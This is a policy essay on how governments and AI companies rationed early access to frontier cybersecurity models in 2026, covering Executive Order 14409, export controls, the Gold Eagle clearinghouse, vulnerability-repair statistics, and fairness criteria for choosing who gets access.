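A government can order companies to share what they find, and it can use intelligence about whom attackers are targeting. The US government took a formal role in early access on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which instructs federal agencies on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing the same day. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes the change in policy to the abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's security model. The administration was wary of regulating AI companies, so it chose a voluntary scheme.

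### The main parts of the order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 30 days to issue directives and guidance to help federal, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure "such as rural hospitals ..." get AI security tools. These can include the strongest models where appropriate. Such small operators would struggle to get onto an AI company's invitation list, and the order doesn't guarantee them access. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal agencies. The order tells the budget office to look for grant money for applicants who develop AI tools for finding flaws, but not for hospitals that want to use them.

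The Treasury also had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a body that gathers information about flaws from many sources and passes it on. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse is supposed to find and confirm flaws, coordinate scanning so that teams don't duplicate work, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. If three AI companies find the same bug in an image library, the clearinghouse could send its maintainer one report instead of three. Prioritising repairs requires judging how critical each piece of software is, but the order gives no method for doing so.

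The order also gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a new model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order doesn't define the abilities in question, promises developers the results only "as appropriate", and sets no deadline for an answer. A developer therefore has little basis for challenging the result.

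Within the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", the organisations that will have early access. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The 30 days come before the release to partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could wait much longer, because the order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model first.

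The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. A&O Shearman notes that the order gives no criteria for the choice. The order states only the purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. A bank, a chip maker, a security company, and a volunteer whose library is in the products of all three could each claim to serve that purpose. The existing American definition of critical software would at least have given officials a list of product types, but the order doesn't mention it.

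The order also states that nothing in its section on models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. The legal analysis site Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a law authorising such a requirement to impose one. But the disclaimer doesn't stop officials from restricting a model under some other law, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that the disclaimer does not address export controls.

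Under a final clause that is standard in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A rural hospital that gets no help can't sue under the order, and neither can a company that officials reject as a trusted partner.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models and that Anthropic took both offline to comply. The company had 90 minutes to do so, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit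 filed in a lawsuit to make the government publish its rules. That was presumably too little time to sort users by nationality.

The department had never used this authority to control access to an AI model, and the law was an awkward fit. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and the department has said that potential access doesn't count as release. The department could instead have tried to list the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

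Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's decision arbitrary, because an Amazon report about a way around the safeguards had apparently prompted it, rather than a formal test with agreed thresholds. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. Stamos now works for an AI security company, but many other security experts also criticised the government's action. Officials may have had classified information that the critics had not seen.

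Mythos 5 came back first, for a limited group of trusted partners that government agencies had picked. The government has not published the partners' names or how it chose them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July. By then, most defenders had been without them for more than two weeks, however critical their software was.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

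On 26 June, while the Anthropic controls were still in place, OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to release its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers. The government approved each customer individually, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI did not name the customers when it announced the release. It considered the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged possible unforeseen risks.

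OpenAI also objected publicly to the arrangement. It accepted the preview as a temporary step towards wider release, but did not think government control of access should "become the long-term default". The objection is partly commercial, since each week of preview delayed sales of its flagship product. OpenAI isn't against restricted releases in general, as it later limited GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist security model, to customers it had approved itself. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, so restricting it also kept it from people who wanted it to write reports or analyse data.

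*OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 in early July, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had done further tests and OpenAI had sent experts to Washington to answer questions. The executive order had given the NSA the main decision about models, but the framework was still unfinished, so officials seem to have improvised. Outsiders will find it hard to check what the tests showed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models.

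| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export-control directive | Request to the company |
| Timing | After release | Before wide release |
| Notice | 90 minutes | Talks between company and officials |
| Early access | At first none, then unnamed partners for Mythos 5 | About 20 customers, each approved by the government |
| Length of restriction | 18 days | 13 days |

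OpenAI's participation was voluntary in that no known directive compelled it, but refusing would have been risky because the company had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in an afternoon. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only. That is probably right for a company with a model as strong as these, but less so for smaller developers, whom officials may never approach.

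### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but kept it private. On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the contents, citing sources who knew about the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During its 30 days with a model, the government must store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Various officials review the models, rather than a single office, so it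 may be hard to tell who is responsible for a decision.

Objections came from across the political spectrum. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the document. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the test, since disclosing it could show developers how to score below the threshold or show attackers what officials fear, but he saw no good reason to hide how the programme works.

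Protect Democracy requested the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and its list of withheld records. The 30 records total 60 pages and include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.

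One of the government's grounds for refusing to release the document was an exemption for classified information. In early August, however, an unnamed White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that the government would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or they may have applied the exemption more broadly than the law allows in their refusal letter. No court was known to have ruled on the refusal by early November.

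The other records show more about how the government selects partners. Of the 30, 28 are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. They date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, to 17 September, so the clearances continued after GPT-5.6 became widely available. The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted.

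If the government's explanation describes the whole process, officials choose mainly from organisations that already buy from AI companies. Suppose a company submits a list of 300 customers and officials clear 20. They can remove a customer with suspicious foreign ties and favour a power company over a games studio. But they will not find a small billing firm that half the country's clinics rely on, or the maintainer of the image library, unless it is already a customer. Officials may also add names, but the explanation doesn't mention any.

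### The clearinghouse since July

The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) listed the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) and the Department of War as partners, along with unnamed open-source and infrastructure organisations. It said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and prioritising flaws but gave no figures. Anthropic's dashboard, by contrast, shows how many findings reach each stage between discovery and repair.

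Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, adds that the public could not use it. Experts consulted in August for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

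Companies also have reasons not to report flaws. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks might expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The worry is understandable because the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and also houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

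A 2015 law protects companies from some liability for sharing such information, but it has repeatedly needed renewal and lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. When Protect Democracy sued in September, the protections were due to expire at the end of that month, and the Senate's proposed extension would have kept them only until 11 December. Few banks would want to build a reporting system that depends on protections Congress renews for a few months at a time.

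By early December little had emerged about how Gold Eagle works in practice. Protect Democracy had asked for the participation terms given to AI companies, but the government's October list included no such record. On 4 October Trump announced a separate task force to coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators and AI companies. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force did not include CISA, the agency that small operators were supposed to turn to under the June order.

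A breach of a Treasury system has since raised another concern, that a body collecting unrepaired software flaws would be a very attractive target for attackers. No public information links the breach to Gold Eagle. Bank regulators told a House committee on 1 December that they were being vigilant (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*).

### Access for allied governments and foreign defenders

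Executive Order 14409 names only domestic recipients of help, but it doesn't restrict trusted partner status to American organisations, so officials could choose ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, or NATO. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not reply to repeated requests. They may have been negotiating in private, or they may not have known either.

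Foreign defenders can also get access directly from the AI companies, as some of Anthropic's Glasswing members have, but this access still depends on the US government. The directive of 12 June applied to foreign nationals, with no exception for allies in public accounts of it. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Since October, US officials have also helped review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. A European team that tests power grids may therefore need US approval to use the best tool.

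In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy connects these events with AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and develop AI without needing another country's permission. Reddy notes that within weeks of the June order, the US government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models through a supposedly voluntary system.

The problem is greatest for software that matters mainly abroad. If American officials give early access to Microsoft, a hospital in Lyon benefits as much as one in Ohio. But they have little reason to choose a supplier that handles payments for most French clinics and has no American customers. The order doesn't require US officials to consult the DORA list of suppliers critical to European finance, or any other foreign assessment.

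### What officials can contribute

Officials have better information about threats than AI companies do. A company sees how people misuse its own models, while intelligence agencies may know which water systems a hostile state has been probing. If CISA's confidential list of systemically important entities survived the 2025 policy review, it would be a much better starting point for choosing who gets early access than an AI company's customer list.

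Governments also have a public mandate. Voters can replace them and lawmakers can summon officials, as the House committee did with bank regulators in December, while an AI company answers mainly to its owners. Governments also have a duty to serve people whom companies would find unprofitable. The June order named rural hospitals, community banks and utilities three months before OpenAI announced subsidies for similar groups, which will still need protection after the subsidies run out.

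In 2026 the US government made little visible use of these advantages. Choosing from customer lists mostly wastes its knowledge of organisations that AI companies have never heard of. About 20 places could cover only a small share of the thousands of community banks and local utilities, and nobody outside the process knows whether any of them got one. A small group could still protect many people if it consisted of suppliers that small operators rely on, such as the companies that run community banks' payment systems. The government may have chosen such companies, but there is no public evidence that it did.

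### Secrecy, favour and delay

The risk that attackers would target named partners is a good reason to keep the names secret, but a weaker reason to keep the selection criteria secret. European financial supervisors published their selection criteria.

Secret criteria also make it impossible to rule out political favour. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and Transformer could not tell whether the June directive reflected safety concerns or dislike of the company. Protect Democracy raises the same worry about the choice of partners. The government restricted both companies and lifted Anthropic's controls before it cleared OpenAI's wide release, which is some evidence that it was not simply punishing Anthropic. But it gave Anthropic only 90 minutes, while it negotiated with OpenAI. A customer that had quarrelled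 with the administration could be dropped from a list of partners without outsiders noticing.

Even honest officials may favour organisations that know how to approach them. A&O Shearman advised companies in critical sectors to contact the agencies early to improve their chances of selection. Wilson Sonsini warned that partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continued cooperation with the government. A large bank can pay lawyers to handle these steps. Stan (2026) makes a similar point about developers in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noting that officials largely left open-source developers out of the briefings.

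The effects of delay are harder to judge. If trusted partners use the time to repair widely used products, even people still waiting for the model benefit. But the delay hurts defenders outside the group, whose attackers may be using open models that the framework doesn't cover. GPT-5.6's thirteen-day delay probably did little harm, because other strong models were available. Thirty days for the government and an unlimited period for partners could do much more harm if the new model found flaws that older ones missed and attackers had a comparable model.

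There is also no known way to appeal in time. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply, but there is no published procedure for applying to the government as a trusted partner. The no-rights clause doesn't remove protections under other laws, so a rejected company might still have a legal case, but it would first have to learn that officials had considered it. Protect Democracy filed a records request to find out, and the government refused it after 84 days.

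## From criticality to priority

Even a perfect ranking of critical software would not be enough to decide whom to help first, because the value of help depends on how much harm it prevents.

### A worked example

One way to compare two candidates is to estimate how many people the help would spare from a serious attack each year:

$$V = N \times p \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of people an attack would harm, $p$ is the chance of such an attack within a year, and $r$ is the share of that chance that the help removes.

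Suppose system A has 100 million users, a 2% yearly chance of a serious attack and a strong security team that already finds most flaws. Access to a better model would cut its risk by only a tenth. System B has 20 million users, a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack and hardly any security staff. With access and paid help, it could halve its risk.

| System and help | $N$ | $p$ | $r$ | Expected victims spared per year |
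|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, model access | 100 million | 2% | 10% | 200,000 |
| B, model access and paid help | 20 million | 10% | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| B, model access but nobody to apply patches | 20 million | 10% | 5% | 100,000 |

A ranks first by criticality because it has five times as many users. The two tie on risk because each would average two million victims a year without help. The differences in the last column therefore come entirely from $r$.

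Model access alone protects 100,000 of B's users, and adding engineers to apply the patches protects another 900,000. A programme that offers only model access should start with A, while one that also pays for engineers should start with B.

Nobody could know these numbers exactly, but the order stays the same even if they are fairly far off. If paid help halves B's risk, B stays ahead as long as its yearly chance of an attack is above 2%. If that chance is 10%, B stays ahead as long as the help removes more than a tenth of the risk.

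Cost can change the order again. If access for A costs $100,000 and the package for B costs $1 million, helping A spares two people per dollar and helping B spares one. If there are ten systems like A, a funder with $1 million would do better to help all ten than to help B. The formula also treats an attack on 100 million people as five times as bad as an attack on 20 million. The larger attack may be more than five times as bad, because fewer unaffected people and services would remain to help. A funder who gave each of A's victims more than five times the weight of each of B's would put A first.

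The PyPI study similarly multiplied a package's reach by how much its maintenance could improve. Neither calculation is precise enough to rank candidates with similar scores, but both show when a criticality ranking puts the wrong candidate first.

### Why help may change little

The share $r$ depends on how often a model finds the flaw an attacker would have used, someone confirms it, someone writes a fix, and users install it. Suppose these steps succeed 80%, 50%, 50% and 60% of the time. The help then removes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of the risk from such flaws. A model that found every flaw would raise this to 15%. Enough maintainers to fix every confirmed flaw would raise it to 24%.

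Many attacks don't use a software flaw. The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* compares five attacks and campaigns against critical infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. All five exploited poor configuration, such as remote access without a second proof of identity, and three involved no major software vulnerability. The attack on Change Healthcare was similar. An operator in that position would probably gain more from a week of help with its logins than from a week of code scanning.

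Operators also have reasons to delay installing an available patch. Ellis (2026) points out in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* that an attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, but a bad patch can stop a company's payroll or disrupt a hospital. Defenders therefore test changes and wait for approval. CrowdStrike's faulty update is a good argument for this caution, even though it gives attackers more time.

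### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* also sets out a method for deciding which defenders should get AI security tools. Its strategy, differential access, is to shape who can use these tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer first measures what its model can do, because a riskier model calls for a stricter approach.

- **Promote access** suits lower-risk abilities. Developers spread the tools as widely as they can, through open release, early trials or subsidies.
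- **Manage access** suits medium-risk abilities. Developers vet users and let trusted groups do more than the public.
- **Deny by default** suits the highest-risk abilities, such as a system that would give ordinary criminals the skills of a state's hackers. Only a few defenders get access, though the developer should still look for ways to help others.

The developer then assesses each defender's criticality and its maturity, which covers both how secure the organisation is and how readily it can adopt AI tools. This produces three priority groups:

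| Type of defender | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Apple, Microsoft, large cloud and security companies | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many operators of power and water systems | First, with extra support |
| Lower-criticality force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent security researchers, universities | Second |

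System A is a keystone defender and system B is a low-maturity critical actor. The paper puts both in its first group and offers no formula for choosing between them. It notes that keystone defenders have strong commercial reasons to adopt AI without being asked, which lowers the value of helping them. But early access would still speed them up, and a faster repair to an operating system protects everyone who runs it.

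The advice on system B is harder to apply. The paper recommends advanced access only for organisations that meet basic security standards and can use the tools, and many low-maturity operators would not qualify. It suggests working through their suppliers instead. A company that makes control equipment or monitors networks for fifty utilities may have engineers that none of the fifty can afford. This is a good solution where such a supplier exists, but it leaves out volunteer maintainers, who have none.

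Four example schemes show how the approaches could work in practice. In an accelerator for infrastructure security, start-ups and established vendors would get early access to models, and governments would provide places to test new products. In a scheme for security researchers, many vetted people could have a model write exploits that it refuses to write for anyone else, while the developer monitored their use. Keystone defenders in a rapid response force would search their own products for flaws before release and repair them faster. The owners of the most dangerous models would keep them to themselves and use them to test other organisations' systems.

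The programmes of 2026 resemble several of these. Project Glasswing began much like the rapid response force, and the verification programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are close to the scheme for researchers. Anthropic later adopted part of the testing idea too. According to SecurityWeek, the company's Claude Security product began scanning customers' code with Mythos 5 in August, returning the findings without giving customers the model. Someone who stole a customer's password could still get a dangerous list of flaws, but not a general tool for writing attacks.

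### What early access produced

Anthropic reported in May that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly a month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. The update included some evidence of repairs, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, but no total for flaws fixed. By October the partners had 129,000 verified findings, according to *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026). That number may include minor flaws, so comparing it with the May figure could exaggerate the growth.

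Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is a separate effort and easier to check. By late May its model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. This matters for triage because Anthropic contacts maintainers partly in order of severity.

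Repairs came more slowly. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. It gave three reasons: many reports were still recent, some projects fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The figures for flaws of every severity show how far each stage had moved by November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
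| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The May counts of reports and patches come from a dashboard that Anthropic had just opened, and the November counts come from its latest update. The patched share doubled, but the backlog grew. Between May and November, reports increased by about 21 a day and known patches by about 3 a day. If Anthropic had stopped sending reports on 2 November, maintainers working at that pace would have needed more than three years to clear the backlog. The real backlog is smaller, partly because some reports describe bugs that need no repair. Still, the recency of the reports explains less of the gap between reports and patches than it did in May.

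*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher assessment. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The dashboard's total is higher, at 629, probably because the ledger withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes. VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, most of which maintainers had not yet received. Comparing the fixes with reported flaws is fairer, but the result is still unimpressive.

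VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The number is weak evidence either way, because attackers rarely exploit most known flaws, these are new, and few should be exploited if a programme finds them before attackers do.

The criticism about duplicates is stronger. The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic acknowledges in its dashboard notes that many reported findings repeated its own earlier ones and that it has stopped counting the repeats. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by early October the company had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings directly to maintainers who had asked for everything.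 The November dashboard lists 3,225 such findings, so those maintainers probably received well over a thousand repeats.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%, by November. Most of the delay comes afterwards, when somebody has to work out whether the flaw matters and change the code without breaking anything. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average in the spring. That is quick for one flaw, but too slow for a maintainer who has thirty to fix.

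Curl shows how much work can come before any repair. Stenberg, its lead maintainer, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tracked, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine. If each of the 25 decisions took half a day, the low end of his estimate for assessing a report, together they took more than twelve working days.

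This rejection rate is consistent with the 94% that outside firms confirmed, because curl's reports came through OSS Scanner, a newer service that sends findings no person has reviewed. Curl is also an unusually well-examined project, so a model has fewer serious flaws left to find.

According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company created OSS Scanner because its own reviewers could not keep up. Projects that join get free periodic scans and do the checking themselves.

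The rules for joining are a rare published example of a company using criticality to set priority. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) lists factors including a project's users, its exposure to attack, how many other projects depend on it and its Criticality Score. It also describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible because unreviewed findings would overwhelm a project like system B. But the quiet library from the earlier examples could be disadvantaged both because its inactivity lowers its Criticality Score and because its maintainer has no time to deal with the results.

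The pressure will increase in 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the secrecy period for flaws reported on or after 1 January. The period falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others. The company argues that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time.

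Suppose a volunteer can fix two flaws a week and receives twenty serious reports at once. The work takes ten weeks, which fits within a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, the volunteer would fix about eight in time, and the other twelve could become public without a patch. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends many findings to one project, and by including a proposed patch where it can. It will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The announcement does not list a shortage of maintainers as a reason for an extension.

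Supplying fixes with reports seems to help. In August the security firm Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers had accepted 466 fixes, equal to 23% of the reports, and were still deciding on another 213. Anthropic's share in November was about half that. The difference may partly reflect the choice of projects, since a firm that works closely with 70 codebases can pick ones whose maintainers want help.

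Repairs go faster when they do not depend on volunteers, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) illustrates. An internal "issue" may be as small as a wrong setting, so the count is not equivalent to the 629 known open-source patches, but the gap is very wide.

### The dispute over rationing

Both sides of the argument about access cite the risk of misuse. In May Anthropic defended giving access to a small group first, arguing that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from using such a model to cause severe harm. If the first users are companies such as Apple and Microsoft, their repairs also protect millions of people who never use the model.

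OpenAI argued for admitting many defenders and controlling what each could do. Its approved users could ask GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a published vulnerability to check that a patch worked. The model would still refuse to try the exploit on a live website, steal passwords or help malware avoid detection. OpenAI expected to widen access as its checks on identity and purpose improved.

The misuse argument for wide access is that attackers can steal a model, use an open one or build their own, while defenders who obey the rules wait for approval. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the resulting gap an "offensive overhang".

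Suppose each approved organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of having its login stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. A small programme can therefore rely mainly on choosing its members well, whereas a large one has to assume that some accounts will be stolen and depend on monitoring and on what the model refuses to do.

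The harm from a stolen login depends on what else the thief could have used. If an open model is nearly as good, the login adds little, and keeping defenders out does more harm than letting them in. If the restricted model is far ahead, the reverse is true. The case for limiting access to a small group is therefore strongest just after a breakthrough and weakens every month afterwards. Anthropic's position moved accordingly. In June it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and in October it opened applications to anyone who could pass its checks.

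The results so far don't show that a wider programme would have done better. When it launched its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" through Glasswing. But the shortage was in repairs, so more members would have helped only if they could fix what they found. A software company that scans its own products can fix them. A researcher who scans a volunteer's library usually adds to the volunteer's workload, which is a reason to ask force multipliers for tested fixes as well as reports.

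### What is still scarce

Since verified defenders can now apply for strong models, most of them don't need a place on a private list. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) expect repair to remain the bottleneck, and the figures support them.

Money helps if it reaches the people who do the repairs. According to TNW (2026), the $35 million in credits that Anthropic announced in August is for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and fixes, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. Redesign could do the most good in the long run because it prevents flaws that would otherwise need triage, but all three uses still require skilled people.

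Anthropic has started a programme that supplies operators of power, water and transport systems with on-site engineers as well as models and threat research. This comes closest to the paid help that made system B the better choice. Engineers are much harder to share than computing time because each can work for only one operator at a time, so whoever assigns them has to decide which operators will wait.

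## Rules that would make the choice accountable

Health systems have long had to ration treatment, and reasonable people disagree about whether to favour the sickest patients, those a treatment would help most, or the largest number. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that people who disagree about the right answer can still accept a decision if the procedure behind it is fair. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces this approach to their article, which was about insurers. The approach fits AI companies well because insurers are also often private companies, and their unelected staff decide who goes without care.

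### Conditions for a fair choice

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, explains Daniels and Sabin's four conditions. The relevance condition requires a decision to rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people, who look for terms they can justify to each other, would accept as relevant. For software, they would probably accept how many people a failure would hurt, how badly, whether help would prevent it, and whether the applicant can keep a dangerous model safe, but they would not accept how much the applicant pays the AI company.

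The publicity condition requires deciders to publish their decisions and their reasons, since "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* applied the four conditions to an Ontario programme for shortening hospital waiting times. Most of its expert panels used similar reasons and tried to rely on scientific evidence, but they never stated those reasons explicitly or applied them consistently. The relevance condition was therefore judged only partly met. Anthropic's 100-million-people estimate has a similar weakness, because outsiders can't tell whether the company applied it the same way to the organisations it left out.

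The appeals condition lets people challenge a decision and requires deciders to be able to change it when someone raises a new consideration. DORA's right to be heard partly meets this condition, but only for suppliers that officials propose to add. The enforcement condition requires voluntary commitments or public regulation to ensure that the other three conditions are met.

Enforcement is the weakest point in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of the most advanced AI, argues that an agreement among the leading companies would not bind them. Executive Order 14409 gives rejected applicants no enforceable rights. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts it with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

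Two more rules would suit software. The first would limit conflicts of interest, because AI companies sell to the applicants they judge, and the engineers best able to review a project may work for its competitors or its largest users. The second would set an end date for each decision, because a library can become critical within a year if a popular product adopts it, and a member chosen in April may have little need for the same help by December.

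A fair procedure can still give a poor answer, and the four conditions don't settle how to weigh a few deaths against millions of people locked out of their bank accounts. The comparison with health care also fails in one respect, because patients know when they have been refused treatment but not which software library runs their infusion pump. If only maintainers can apply and appeal, the people with most at stake have no say. Hospitals, regulators and patient groups should therefore be able to do both on a project's behalf.

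### The linux-distros list

When someone finds a flaw in a component that several Linux distributions share, each distribution has to publish its own fix. A private mailing list, linux-distros, gives their security staff advance notice. Openwall, the security project that runs the list, publishes the rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. They allow a flaw to stay secret for at most 14 days and recommend fewer than seven.

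The list's administrator, who uses the name Solar Designer, wrote down the criteria for joining in June 2017 and invited the public to suggest changes. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and must be more than a copy of another distribution, unless it can justify an exception. It must show at least a year of publicly recorded security fixes, released within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a person with years of activity on the related public list and no ties to the applicant, must vouch for at least one of the distribution's representatives. Members must also contribute work.

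The nine criteria mainly test whether advance notice would help anyone, and none concerns how much harm the distribution's failure would cause. Solar Designer (2017), in *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, reasons that users of a distribution that takes a long time to fix flaws would gain little from an extra week. The same consideration put system B ahead of system A in the priority calculation.

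Applicants post their requests on the public list, where anyone can comment, and the administrator handles them. In 2023 someone from a firm that described itself as one of China's largest cloud providers asked how to join. Solar Designer (2023), in *How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative?*, pointed to the criteria and to examples of earlier requests. Any company can ask and get this information without connections, but a newcomer will find it harder than a well-connected company to get someone to vouch for it.

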